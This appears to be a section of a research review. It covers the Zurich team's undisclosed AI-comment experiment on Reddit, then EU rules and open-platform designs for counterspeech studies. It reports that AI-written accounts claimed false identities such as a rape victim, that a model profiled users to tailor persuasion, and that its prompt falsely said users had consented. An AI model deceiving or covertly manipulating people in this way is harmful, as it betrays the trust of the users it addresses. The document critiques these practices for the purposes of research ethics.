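Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran an undisclosed AI experiment on Reddit, according to Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025). The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports that they posted 1,783 AI-written comments in r/changemyview, a subreddit where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it.

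The accounts did not disclose that an AI was writing, and they also claimed false identities. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) lists some of these, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. A separate model inferred people's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their posting histories so that the arguments could be tailored to them. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reproduces that model's prompt, which stated that the users "have provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data", although they had done neither.

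The subreddit's moderators made the experiment public on 26 April 2025 and complained to the university. The researchers, who remained anonymous, apologised for breaking the community's rule against AI-written comments. They said that they had checked every comment for harm, that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rule.

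In its first reply, as the moderators quoted it, the university said the lead researcher had received a formal warning, but it called the risks minimal and the insights important, and declined to block publication. A spokesperson then told 404 Media that the ethics committee had considered the study "exceptionally challenging". The committee's advice, which was not legally binding, was that the team should justify its approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules.

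Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". He said it broke Reddit's user agreement as well as the subreddit's rules, and that the company was preparing formal legal demands. Reddit banned the accounts and promised better detection of inauthentic content. The researchers decided not to publish.

The university said its committee would review such studies more strictly and coordinate with online communities before experiments. The faculty's September 2025 guide has detailed rules on deception but doesn't mention consulting online communities.

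Gilbert, Zimmer and Matias judged the experiment unethical in *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest*, a statement for the Coalition for Independent Technology Research. The bioethicist Samia Hurst told Horizons that consent should be required even when risks are low, because people who take part in a study are doing the researchers a service and are entitled to know what it involves.

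The researchers' argument about feasibility is partly right, because labelling each comment would have changed what they were measuring. But the argument doesn't explain why they couldn't ask the moderators, who had worked with researchers before, or why the accounts needed invented traumas. If the moderators had refused, the researchers couldn't have run the study in that forum, but that is a different problem from the study being scientifically invalid.

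The experiment with Llama 3 also used accounts that didn't disclose that AI wrote their replies, but it differed in most other respects. The accounts posed as ordinary users without claiming a gender, ethnicity or beliefs, the model didn't profile the people who had posted hate speech, and the team debriefed those people.

Sarah Gilbert, who co-wrote the coalition statement, also asked whether people in r/changemyview would still trust that they were talking to humans. Losing that trust would also affect research. If users of a forum suspect every unfamiliar account of being a bot, the next experiment there will measure the effect of that suspicion as well as the effect of the reply.

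### What platforms and EU law allow

Podolak and colleagues read X's rules in 2023 as permitting automation that counters hate speech. A new team shouldn't rely on that reading, because X's published automation rules have long barred automated replies based on keyword searches alone, and researchers usually begin looking for hateful posts with such a search. Having a person approve each reply improves safety, but X may still consider the account automated, so it is safest to get written permission first. On Reddit, researchers have to follow both the company's rules and those of each subreddit.

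Data access is a separate obstacle. X has restricted the data feeds that researchers once used freely, although it has published its recommendation algorithm and the data behind Community Notes, its system for user-written corrections. Reddit has historically shared more data but kept its core software closed. Condom-Tibau and colleagues note that neither platform lets outsiders change a working component and test it on users.

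Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to give qualifying researchers access to public data for studies of systemic risks, which include the spread of illegal content. Since 29 October 2025, researchers have also been able to apply through national regulators for data that platforms don't publish. For a counterspeech trial, this might include how many people saw each reply. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing access to public data.

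But Article 40 only gives researchers a right to observe. They can't use it to make a platform post replies, hide replies from half its users, or allow an account that breaks its rules.

The EU's AI Act affects what the replies have to disclose. Article 50, which the Act made applicable from 2 August 2026, contains two relevant duties:

- Providers of AI systems that interact directly with people must design them so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious.
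- Anyone who uses AI to write text that informs the public on matters of public interest must disclose this, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

A bot that answers hateful posts and continues the argument on its own falls most clearly under the first duty. A volunteer who edits an AI draft and posts it under her own name has a good case for the exception to the second duty. Undisclosed accounts like those in the Llama 3 experiment are harder to classify, because a person checked each reply but the named account-holder didn't exist. The Act also exempts AI systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research. It is doubtful whether that covers a general commercial model that researchers use in an experiment.

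These duties make a trial of labelled AI replies more useful to a charity in the EU, which might not be allowed to post undisclosed ones. A trial of undisclosed replies could still help to explain why replies fail.

### Experiments on open platforms

In September 2026, Condom-Tibau and colleagues proposed moving experiments to networks where outsiders can change the software. Their main example is Bluesky, which resembles X but separates its posts and accounts from the apps that display them. Anyone can copy the official app, alter it and release the new version, and people who switch to it keep their accounts and followers.

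In a counterspeech trial that shows a reply to some readers and hides it from others, people would consent when they installed the altered app, but they wouldn't know which version they had. The app could record whether the reply appeared on screen, how long someone spent on it, and whether they started a comment but didn't post it. Researchers would learn much more about bystanders from this data than from likes, and outsiders can't see any of it on X.

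The proposal illustrates its approach with a detailed plan for a study of misinformation labels, but the study has not been completed. Running such an experiment would take serious engineering, because the team would have to remove Bluesky's branding from the app, replace its data collection and support services, and keep its own servers running throughout. Condom-Tibau and colleagues rate the approach low on ease of use. They also rate it low on isolation, because participants continue to talk to people outside the study.

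In their plan, the app hides participants' new posts from outsiders and only pretends to share misinformation when a participant reposts it. This protects people who haven't consented, but in a counterspeech study it would also remove much of the audience whose approval may encourage hate speech.

The approach is weakest for studying people who post hate speech. The replies exist only inside the research app, so these people would not see them unless they had installed it, and few are likely to volunteer. Researchers could instead post the replies publicly on Bluesky, but that would again raise the problem of consent.

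Results from Bluesky may not hold on X or Reddit. Bluesky has far fewer users, and those who install a research app are a small and unusual group. If researchers recruit participants through advertisements, many will be new to the network and have no friends there whose approval they want. X promotes the posts of paying subscribers, while Reddit users vote comments up or down and moderators enforce local rules, so the same reply would reach a different audience on each. Results may not hold over time on the same platform either, since tests of empathetic messages on Twitter and later on X gave conflicting results.

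Some findings should apply across platforms better than others. Whether a rebuttal makes a hateful claim less convincing probably depends mostly on the reader and the text, but a reader's decision to speak up afterwards depends on who is watching and what usually happens to people who object. Researchers could check this by posting the same labelled replies on Bluesky and X in the same weeks and comparing deletions, which they can measure on both. If the results differed, researchers would have little reason to expect the more detailed findings about Bluesky's bystanders to apply on X.
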